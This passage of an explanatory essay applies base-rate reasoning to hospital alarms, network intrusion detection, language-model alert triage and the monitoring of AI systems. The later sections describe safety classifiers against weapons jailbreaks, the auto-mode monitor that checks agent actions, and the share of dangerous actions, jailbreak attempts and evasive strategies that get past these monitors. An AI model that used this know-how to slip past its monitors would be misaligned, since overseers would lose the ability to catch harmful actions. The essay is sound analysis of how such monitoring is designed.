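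In the cases the model caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The study did not measure whether the earlier warning saved lives. Wong and colleagues note that reported overall performance has generally been better for three rival systems, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using Epic's original model.

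### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

Like TCAS, a bedside monitor lacks information that people have, such as whether a nurse is washing the patient. The Utah researchers calculated that automatically detecting suctioning, washing and similar care, together with the 19-second delay, would cut the number of alarms nobody acted on from 934 to 274.

Arrests have a much higher base rate than mid-air collisions. In the San Francisco units, 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest in 48,173 hours of monitoring, or about one per 2,800 hours, compared with one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Even so, there were about 22,000 audible alarms for each patient who had an arrest. Many of these alarms concerned lesser problems, and some may have helped staff prevent an arrest, but the number of alarms is a larger part of the problem here than the rarity of the danger.

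A pilot who obeys a false advisory makes a needless maneuver, whereas a nurse who responds to a false alarm usually only has to check the patient. That difference alone would justify a lower alert threshold for hospital monitors than for cockpit advisories. But a nurse who is checking one patient is away from the others, so each additional false alarm does more harm when the ward is busy.

Air traffic controllers are therefore more comparable to nurses than pilots are, although a controller may need only a glance at the radar to check an alert. On the children's ward, by contrast, the alarm messages sent to nurses' phones contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse had to walk to the room to learn what was wrong.

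Few alarms need as immediate a response as a resolution advisory. Of the six types that Drew and colleagues checked, *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* classifies only ventricular fibrillation and asystole as clear emergencies whenever the alarm is true. These two types produced 950 of the 12,671 alarms, and 39% of the 950 were true. A hospital could reserve its most urgent sound for these two types and for ventricular tachycardia that has lasted ten seconds, and send the other alarms as messages that state the cause.

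## Intrusion detection in computer networks

An intrusion detection system searches computer logs or network traffic for signs that someone has broken in or is trying to. As on a hospital ward, a few people have to handle all the alerts. The difference is that an intruder can learn what triggers an alert and avoid it.

### One security officer and a million records

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write a million audit records a day, each recording something a user or program did. The site has one or two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alerts.

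With two intrusions a day, 20 of the million records are intrusive, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Axelsson treats every ten records as one event, so two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions and the base rate is the same. If the system catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of an alert as

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 67%

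The officer receives two true alerts and one false alert on an average day, so a third of the alerts are false even with a perfect hit rate. The table repeats the calculation for a lower hit rate and a higher false alarm rate.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |
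| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% |

Missing 30% of intrusions hardly changes the share of alerts that are true, while a hundredfold increase in the false alarm rate reduces that share to almost zero. Axelsson therefore concluded that false alarms, not misses, limit how useful intrusion detection systems can be. The target of a 70% hit rate with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a d′ of about 4.8.

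The target also depends on Axelsson's assumption that the officer will lose faith in the system if half of its alarms are false. He based this on research on power stations and factories, because nobody had tested it in computer security. However, the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments kept checking alarms that were mostly false.

The officer's time also limits how many alerts the system can usefully raise. According to a user study in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a perfect hit rate, the day's 102 alerts would take 17 to 34 hours. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be 12 alerts, two of them true, which would take two to four hours. An officer who kept checking could manage that, so Axelsson's target may be about ten times stricter than the workload requires.

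### Unusual is not the same as hostile

Signature detection looks for patterns that experts have linked to known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or computer and flags whatever is unusual, so it can in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

Most unusual events are harmless. Someone works late, an administrator installs a program, or a new project starts moving large files. If a detector flags the most unusual one in 1,000 events, Axelsson's site will get 100 alerts a day even when there is no intrusion. For half of the alerts to be true at a base rate of 2 in 100,000, an intrusion must be about 50,000 times as likely as a harmless event to cross the threshold. A narrow signature can come close to this ratio because few harmless events match it. If its designer makes it more general to catch variations of an attack, more harmless events will match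 too.

Normal behavior also changes over time. If scores for harmless events follow a bell curve, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 puts the threshold 4.3 standard deviations above their average. If new software raises that average by half a standard deviation, false alarms rise from one a day to about eight. The detector can be retrained continually on what is normal, but Axelsson points out that an intruder could then train it to accept an attack as normal.

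Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, measured how well rarity separates true alerts from false ones. They ranked the alerts in eight datasets by how rarely each type occurred within a day. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Ranking by rarity separated the alerts almost perfectly in one dataset, but in two others it put nearly all the true alerts at the bottom, probably because the attacks triggered many similar alerts.

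### How the detectors of the 1990s compared

In a longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared published test results with the target.

- **Anomaly detectors.** Helman and Liepins had tested two in 1993. Both had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.
- **Detectors trained on system calls**, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Warrender and colleagues had tested several in 1999, mostly on data from working computers. The best result almost met the target.
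- **Signature detectors.** MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tested several for the US defense research agency DARPA. The best came close to the target, and the other two that Axelsson plotted had false alarm rates at least ten times as high as the best one's.

Several systems had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alerts would be true at Axelsson's site. Some did not reach a 70% hit rate even with false alarm rates that high.

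The better results may not hold in ordinary use. The DARPA evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson suspected that its harmless traffic varied too little between training and testing to show how many false alarms new activity would cause. Hit rates also fell sharply when the attacks were new. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites reports from 2000 and 2003 that typically more than 90% of alarms were false, and in many cases as many as 99%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the problem persists for detectors that do not use signatures.

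### Setting the threshold by expected cost

In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) choose the setting with the lowest expected cost. They object to judging a system by its false alarm rate alone.

Their main example uses figures from the DARPA evaluation, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. The detector resembles a Columbia University detector that took part in the evaluation, and a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The table shows the consequences of four of the detector's five settings, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

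| False alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms | Misses | Share of alerts that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 60% | 13 | 17 | 66% | 8,600 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 66% | 33 | 15 | 46% | 7,300 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 70% | 66 | 13 | 31% | 6,500 |
| 15 in 100,000 (best) | 72% | 99 | 12 | 24% | 6,100 |

Without a detection system, all 43 intrusions would be missed, at a cost of 21,500. At the best setting, three-quarters of the alerts are false. At the strictest setting, only one-third are false, but the cost is 40% higher because five more intrusions succeed.

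Ulvila and Gaffney also add a second detector that is worse than the first at every setting. The best policy is then to respond when either detector raises an alert. This catches 86% of intrusions and lowers the total cost to about 3,500, although only 7% of the alerts are true. The calculation assumes the detectors make independent errors. If both missed the same intrusions, the second would add only false alarms.

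One detector produces about 130 alerts a day at its best setting. Checking them at 10 to 20 minutes each would take 22 to 43 hours. An organization with enough analysts could handle them, but a stricter setting could be better for a single officer, as in the earlier example of an operator with limited time.

### Records, sessions and incidents

All these results depend on what counts as one situation. Axelsson counted ten records as one, but acknowledged that a more careful study would use different units for different attacks and detectors. McHugh, whose critique of the DARPA evaluation Ulvila and Gaffney discuss, questioned whether ROC curves are appropriate when detectors use different units. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of one system that examines single data packets and another that examines whole connections.

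Choosing a larger unit raises the base rate but does not by itself make the alerts more accurate. Suppose Axelsson's site has 30 computers and the two intrusions affect different ones. If the unit is one computer for one day, the base rate is 1 in 15 instead of 1 in 50,000. But each computer produces about 3,300 events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per event becomes 3.3% per computer per day. The officer still gets about one false alarm a day, and about two-thirds of the alerts are still true.

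Grouping helps if the system combines the evidence within each group. If a single record separates intrusions from harmless activity with a d′ of 1.5, a 70% hit rate comes with a 16% false alarm rate. Adding up the evidence from ten independent records raises d′ by a factor of √10, to 4.7. At the same hit rate, the false alarm rate then falls to about 1 in 80,000, close to Axelsson's target.

However, records from the same activity are rarely independent, because a program that does something odd once will probably do it again a second later. With a correlation of 0.3 between the records, d′ reaches only about 2.5 and the false alarm rate is 2.6%. The system also has to identify which ten records belong together.

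Yang, Chen and colleagues show in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* how much the unit matters in practice. They studied alerts from a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. Its network monitor produced 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. Only 1,114 of them, or about one in 13,000, belonged to successful attacks.

A single break-in accounted for 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts. In November 2021 an intruder took over a database server and used it to attack other computers, and 1,069 of the alerts recorded its attempts to log in to them. Without this incident, one alert in 1.1 million would have belonged to a successful attack. On the day it happened, the figure was one in 16. Grouping the 1,101 alerts as one incident would have given an analyst one case to investigate, but grouping would also combine many of the false alerts.

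The share of true alerts also depends on what counts as a danger. Besides the successful attacks, Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts into three groups:

- **Attack attempts (27%)** failed to cause damage. Most were scans for weaknesses.
- **Benign triggers (49%)** correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation. These are nuisance alerts, and 2.7 million of them came from outside security companies testing the center's defenses with its agreement.
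- **Unknown (24%)** had no clear cause.

At least 27% of the alerts were true if failed attempts count as dangers, compared with 0.01% if only successful attacks count. Axelsson's base rate also included attempts, but assumed only one or two a day. The center received about 6,500 alerts a day about blocked attempts. A router now blocks the sender automatically, so a person no longer needs to respond to each alert.

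A different threshold would not have caught every attack. The monitor gave no relevant alert for four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and users or other sources reported those four. Most of the 11 began with a stolen or misused account. The center's researchers log in from all over the world, so an intruder with a valid password can look just like one of them.

### Waiting for more signals

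An alert that is too weak to act on can still justify watching a user more closely. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* uses dynamic programming, the method behind ACAS X, to calculate how long to wait after an alert before acting on it. It also derives a "myopic" rule that is easier to apply. In simulations, the myopic rule did better than common policies such as acting after a fixed number of alerts.

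Waiting an hour after an alert can help distinguish intruders from ordinary users. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and that each hour an intruder has a 70% chance of triggering an alert and an ordinary user a 1% chance. After one alert, the probability that the user is an intruder is about 7%. A second alert in the next hour raises it to 83%, while an hour without one lowers it to 2%. However, waiting gives a real intruder an extra hour to steal data or damage the system.

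As with grouped records, the gain depends on the alerts being independent. An ordinary user who triggered the first alert by running an unusual program may still be running it an hour later. If half of these users trigger a second alert, that alert raises the probability of an intruder only to 9%.

Many security teams use a related method called risk-based alerting. The system gives each alert a risk score and flags activity for human review only when a user or computer has accumulated enough risk. Uetz and colleagues tested a version that ranks individual alerts by combining their severity, number, variety, rarity and irregular timing. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

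In the dataset with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, although 95% of the alerts in that tenth were false. Ranking by severity placed only about 29 true alerts in the top tenth.

Much of the gain comes from waiting, because the best version ranks an alert partly by what happens in the following half hour. When Uetz and colleagues restricted it to earlier alerts, the average area fell from 0.92 to 0.75. An intruder who knows the method could also try to evade it by leaving long gaps between the steps of an attack. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, though the method did very well on the one from a real company.

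### Security teams in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements show the same overload. In December 2025, the security team studied in *SherAgent* received thousands of raw alerts a day. After automatic filtering and deduplication, hundreds of high-priority alerts still needed human review. At 10 to 20 minutes each, 300 alerts a day would take 50 to 100 hours of work. Over half of the alerts in a sample of 596 were new to the team, so analysts could not rely on how they had handled the same alert before.

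The share of false alerts depends on where in this process they are counted. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Of the alerts that reached its human reviewers, 34% were true, 17% were correct but harmless, and 49% were false. The share of true alerts was much higher than at the supercomputing center, partly because automatic stages had already removed weaker alerts. Another reason is that the most common true alerts were for exposed credentials, such as passwords, which are far more frequent than break-ins.

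*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that intrusion detection rules caused significantly more unnecessary work if they matched a general characteristic, did not limit repeated alerts, or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. A security team that applied the paper's design principles reduced its workload while maintaining coverage.

More often, analysts add an exception to a noisy rule so it ignores a particular program or user. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced these exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. About 87% were still in place three years later.

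Like the height limits in TCAS, each exception is a decision to miss certain dangers. Exceptions are riskier in computer security because the rules are public and intruders can exploit them. An intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exceptions based on a file's name or location, for example by giving a malicious program the right name.

### Triage by language models

Security teams increasingly use language models for triage, which means deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate further. Google Cloud says its triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, which shows how widely customers use it but not how accurate it is.

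*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organizing a model's work on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, could search the surrounding logs before deciding. Each method wrongly closed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With one method, it closed 99% of attack alerts when no search found any records, compared with 30% when at least one did. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse, and one such method corrected 16 errors but introduced 79.

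Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents in a design called AIDA. The first plans the investigation and proposes a decision, the second runs the searches, the third challenges the proposal, and the fourth decides or asks for more evidence. The fourth agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, because people might never look at a closed alert again. AIDA missed only 3% of the attack alerts and passed on 18% of all alerts.

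That result partly reflects an easy sample. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have passed on every alert from those two rules and caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA did not have this information, but its false alarm rate could be much higher in a network where harmless traffic also causes such errors.

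Two other tests also used a much higher proportion of real attacks than a security team would normally see. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 cases, 60% of them real incidents. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 100 alerts, half of them true. The table shows what each system's results would be if one alert in 10,000 were true, roughly as at the supercomputing center, and its hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same.

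| System | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share true in the test | Share true at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 97% | 1.2% | 95% | 1 in 120 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 100% | 8% | 93% | 1 in 800 |
| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | 97% | 27% | 84% | 1 in 2,700 |

Newer models may well do better, but the base rate will reduce the share of their alerts that are true in the same way. Triage can still save a lot of work. On a day with 24,000 alerts, the low end of the range at the supercomputing center, AIDA would pass on about 280. Analysts would need 47 to 95 hours to check them at 10 to 20 minutes each, and would find about two true alerts.

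## Automated monitoring of AI systems

Companies that run AI models also screen what people ask the models and what the models do. Some classifiers flag conversations in which a user wants help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon, or seems to be in a crisis. Other detectors check the actions of AI agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and send data on a user's behalf. A popular chatbot has so many users that even a very low false alarm rate produces more alerts than any staff could read.

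### One dangerous user in 100,000

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is planning serious violence, and that a classifier judges every user once a week with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Those rates require a d′ of 4.2, higher than that of most detectors in the earlier sections. A second, slower classifier then examines only the flagged users, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

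| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 12,000 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 11,400 | 6 million | 1 in 530 |
| Flagged by both | 10,800 | 60,000 | 1 in 6.5 |

If a person needed five minutes to check each alert, the first classifier alone would require about 12,500 full-time reviewers. Adding the second classifier would reduce that to 150, but it misses another 570 users in addition to the 600 that the first classifier missed.

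Some dangers that developers look for are much more common than this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. At 1.2 billion users, those rates would mean 840,000 and 1.8 million people. Of the first classifier's alerts, 12% would be true for psychosis or mania and 22% for suicidal planning or intent, compared with 0.2% for the invented danger. There would be about 6 million false alerts in each case.

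Even if 78% of alerts are false, that may be acceptable here, because the response to an alert can be mild. OpenAI has expanded access to crisis hotlines and moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. A user who sees an unneeded hotline number loses a few seconds, so the break-even probability for showing it is very low.

The base rates are uncertain because OpenAI measures them with imperfect detectors. If a classifier with a 95% hit rate and a 0.05% false alarm rate flags 0.20% of users, the true base rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (95 − 0.05), or 0.16%. If the false alarm rate is really 0.10%, the base rate is only 0.11%. An error of one false alarm per 2,000 users therefore changes the estimate by a third. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the reported figures, and that its estimates may change materially. As in intrusion detection, the base rate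 also depends on the unit counted. Signs of suicidal planning appeared in 0.15% of users but only 0.05% of messages, even though the definition used for messages was wider and included implicit signs.

### Why two stages are seldom independent

The figure of 60,000 false alerts assumes that the second classifier flags 1% of the harmless users it checks. A developer would usually measure that rate on ordinary harmless users, but the second classifier checks only the 6 million whom the first one flagged because their conversations look dangerous. They might include crime novelists and nurses asking about overdoses, and the second classifier will often flag them for the same reasons as the first.

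If a tenth of the 6 million were people like this, and the second classifier wrongly flagged half of them, they would produce 300,000 false alerts. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, there would be 354,000 false alerts in total instead of 60,000, and only 3% of the final alerts would be true instead of 15%.

Shared errors do less harm among the dangerous users. The cases the first classifier caught are probably the more obvious ones, so the second should catch more than 95% of them. A calculation that assumes independent errors therefore tends to predict too few false alerts and slightly too few hits.

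Cazares explains tiered detection with an example in which two scanners check cargo. The second scanner's hit rate and false alarm rate are based only on the items that the first scanner flagged. In the 2017 version, the second scanner wrongly flags 20 of the 500 harmless items it receives, and 81% of the final alarms are true. Cazares also calculates both rates for the two scanners together, over all 10,100 items. A developer who measures a whole cascade of monitors this way does not need to assume that their errors are independent.

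Cazares points out that the ten bombs the first scanner missed never reach the second, so the buyer has to decide whether ten misses are acceptable before adding a second scanner. The first stage is there only because of cost. If the better scanner were cheap enough to use on everything, the buyer could drop the first one and avoid its misses.

### Screening conversations about weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built Constitutional Classifiers to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model give information it would normally refuse to give. The company trains the classifiers on examples generated from a written set of rules, or constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000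 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor that works in three steps:

1. A linear probe monitors every conversation while the model is writing. It calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway to produce its answer. The probe averages its scores over recent words, so one alarming word is not enough. The delays on hospital alarms filter out brief disturbances in a similar way.
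2. If the average exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier, trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the combined score would have blocked 0.05%, so the second step cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated. The table compares the new system with three others that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

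| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
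| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Using a probe for the first screening saves compute because the probe needs almost none. When a small classifier did the first screening, it used about 77% of the total compute because it had to read everything, even though it needed only a third as much as the larger classifier to process the same text.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Their own version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the other systems refused less than the new one. The evidence on security is also limited. The new system has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but with only one vulnerability found, a difference from the 2025 design at least this large would arise by chance about one time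 in seven.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the false alarm rate is at most one in 2,000. If one conversation in 100,000 were truly dangerous, at most one refusal in 50 could be correct. The average also doesn't show which users are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If scientists made up 1% of the traffic and received half of the refusals, the system would refuse one in 40 of their requests.

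Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the errors of different detectors overlap. On recorded attacks, the scores of two classifiers were more strongly correlated than the scores of the probe and a classifier, although all three had learned from similar data. This is probably because the probe uses the model's internal state instead of the text. So combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The comparison covers only attacks, so it does not show whether the probe and a classifier also share fewer false alarms.

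OpenAI has used a different first stage, a fast classifier that only determines whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology. A slower classifier then assesses whether the conversation is dangerous. For misuse in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers: training the model to refuse, classifiers that read text or activations, and detection after the conversation has ended. If each layer can refuse on its own, their false alarms add up, like those from the many limits on a hospital monitor.

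### Checking the actions of AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In "auto mode", a monitor decides instead. Actions that cannot change anything, and edits to files inside the project, run without a check. For other actions, a model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer. If it flags the action, the same model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning.

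| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 invented data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the base rate. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a million actions would include 100 dangerous ones. The reasoning stage would add about ten misses and remove 81,000 false alarms, so it would be worthwhile unless a miss were nearly 8,000 times as bad as a false alarm. About one in 50 blocked actions would then be dangerous, compared with one in 900 for the filter alone.

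Anthropic limits the harm of a needless block by telling the agent why the action was blocked and letting it look for a safer way to do the task. The monitor escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every false alarm ended the session instead, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would end a third of sessions with 100 checked actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but would also block many actions the user wanted. The 17% figure is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

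Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the cry wolf effect, since nearly every earlier request had been harmless. However, the testers might have been more careful if a mistake could have destroyed their own work.

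The same experiment shows that a person and a classifier can miss the same dangerous commands. Testers rejected 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Requiring a person's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

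### What a balanced test set hides

Developers often test a detector on roughly equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, because a random sample of traffic would contain almost nothing dangerous. If half the test examples were dangerous, 99.5% of the alerts from the first classifier in the ChatGPT example would be correct, compared with 0.2% on real traffic.

Cazares considers a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples efficient, provided that the tester uses it only to measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate, then calculates the share of true alerts from those rates and a realistic base rate. If the danger is very rare, the test needs many harmless examples to measure the false alarm rate precisely enough. A detector that makes no errors on 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless conversations could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%. If one conversation in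 100,000 is dangerous, only about one alert in 300 would then be true.

The harmless examples used to set a threshold also have to resemble real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in their table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But on Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

Results for dangerous examples can vary even more. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment on 253 agent actions in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test. It blocked 27 of 142 dangerous actions and 22 of 111 harmless ones. Dangerous actions made up 55% of those it blocked and 56% of all actions, so a block gave no information about whether an action was dangerous. The experiment used tasks designed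 to vary how much damage an agent could do, and one of Anthropic's models judged the actions, with human checks. Users can't infer from either miss rate what to expect in ordinary work.

Some test sets are deliberately harder than real traffic. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says OpenAI built its mental health tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent average use. Hard tests are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but by themselves they don't show how many failures occur each week. Nor does the 84% that OpenAI reported for its ChatGPT agent's misuse monitor on one test set. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* describes the monitor as moderately robust but warns that sophisticated users may well get past it more often.

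### When to notify the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios of gun violence. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Republic reports that OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

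The automated detector had therefore worked, and the miss came at the last stage, where human reviewers applied a stricter threshold. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

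One terrible miss isn't enough to show that the old threshold was wrong, because that depends on how many similar users OpenAI banned without referring them to the police, and how many of them later hurt anyone. The cost formula can still show what a threshold implies. Suppose a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as police questioning an innocent person, and a referral would prevent one attack in ten. The benefit of a true referral is then 1,000 times the harm of a false one, so referrals break even when the probability of an attack is about 0.1%, far below what most people would call credible and imminent.

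At that break-even probability, however, a company would refer more people than police could investigate. In the ChatGPT example, 15% of the alerts from both classifiers are true, so under the formula the company would refer all of them, including 60,000 innocent users a week. The threshold would therefore have to be stricter than the formula's, as it would for any operator with limited time.

By comparison, OpenAI actually made very few referrals, with more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or about one a week for every 78 million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the announcement contained no breakdown. Outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many referrals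 police found justified. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

Other companies are no more open about their thresholds. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes two referrals that Anthropic made within six weeks, one over alleged threats against its chief executive. Brinsa criticizes the company for publishing no threshold for either.

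Milder responses can have lower alert thresholds. OpenAI says that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) describes another intermediate step, which is to message parents when a teenager's linked account breaks the rules on violence. These steps work like the staged alerts in cars, although a message sent to a parent in error can do serious harm in some families.

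Privacy is the main objection to the whole arrangement. Machine Brief's *OpenAI Would Now Alert Police About the Canadian Shooter* argues that a company that scans private conversations and reports some of them to the police has built "a surveillance architecture", even if a necessary one. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague or sometimes even a therapist. With a stricter threshold, employees read fewer conversations and fewer reach the police, but the software still scans everyone's. The harm from scanning occurs whether or not there is an alert, so it counts against having the system at all and does not belong in C_FA.

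Fear of being reported may also stop people in distress from asking for help. If so, some of the harm falls on users who never trigger an alert, and no review of past alerts would reveal it.

### Misses that nobody counts

Reviewers learn which alerts were false by examining them, but they rarely examine conversations that caused no alert. In the ChatGPT example, the first classifier misses 600 of 12,000 dangerous users, or one in every 2 million of the 1.2 billion users who cause no alert. A team that checked 10,000 of these users at random every week would find a dangerous one about every four years. It could do better by checking mostly users whose scores fell just below the threshold, but it would still overlook dangerous users whose conversations showed hardly any signs.

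The Tumbler Ridge case also involved a miss of this type. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who open new accounts, but that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

Collections of real failures can also leave out the ones nobody noticed. Anthropic's 52 dangerous agent actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety software had already flagged for review, serious harm the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show how often harm occurred in other sessions, and users who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

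### People who adapt to the detector

People change their behavior in response to classifiers, so both the hit rate and the base rate are unstable. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Banning the person after the first detection would keep that chance near 5% if they could not return with another account.

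Repeated attempts also change the base rate. A person who rewrites a refused request 13 times adds 14 dangerous requests to the traffic instead of one. The share of alerts that are true then rises, even if the detector is no better. If bans drive such people to another service, the base rate falls, and a larger share of alerts at the same threshold are false.

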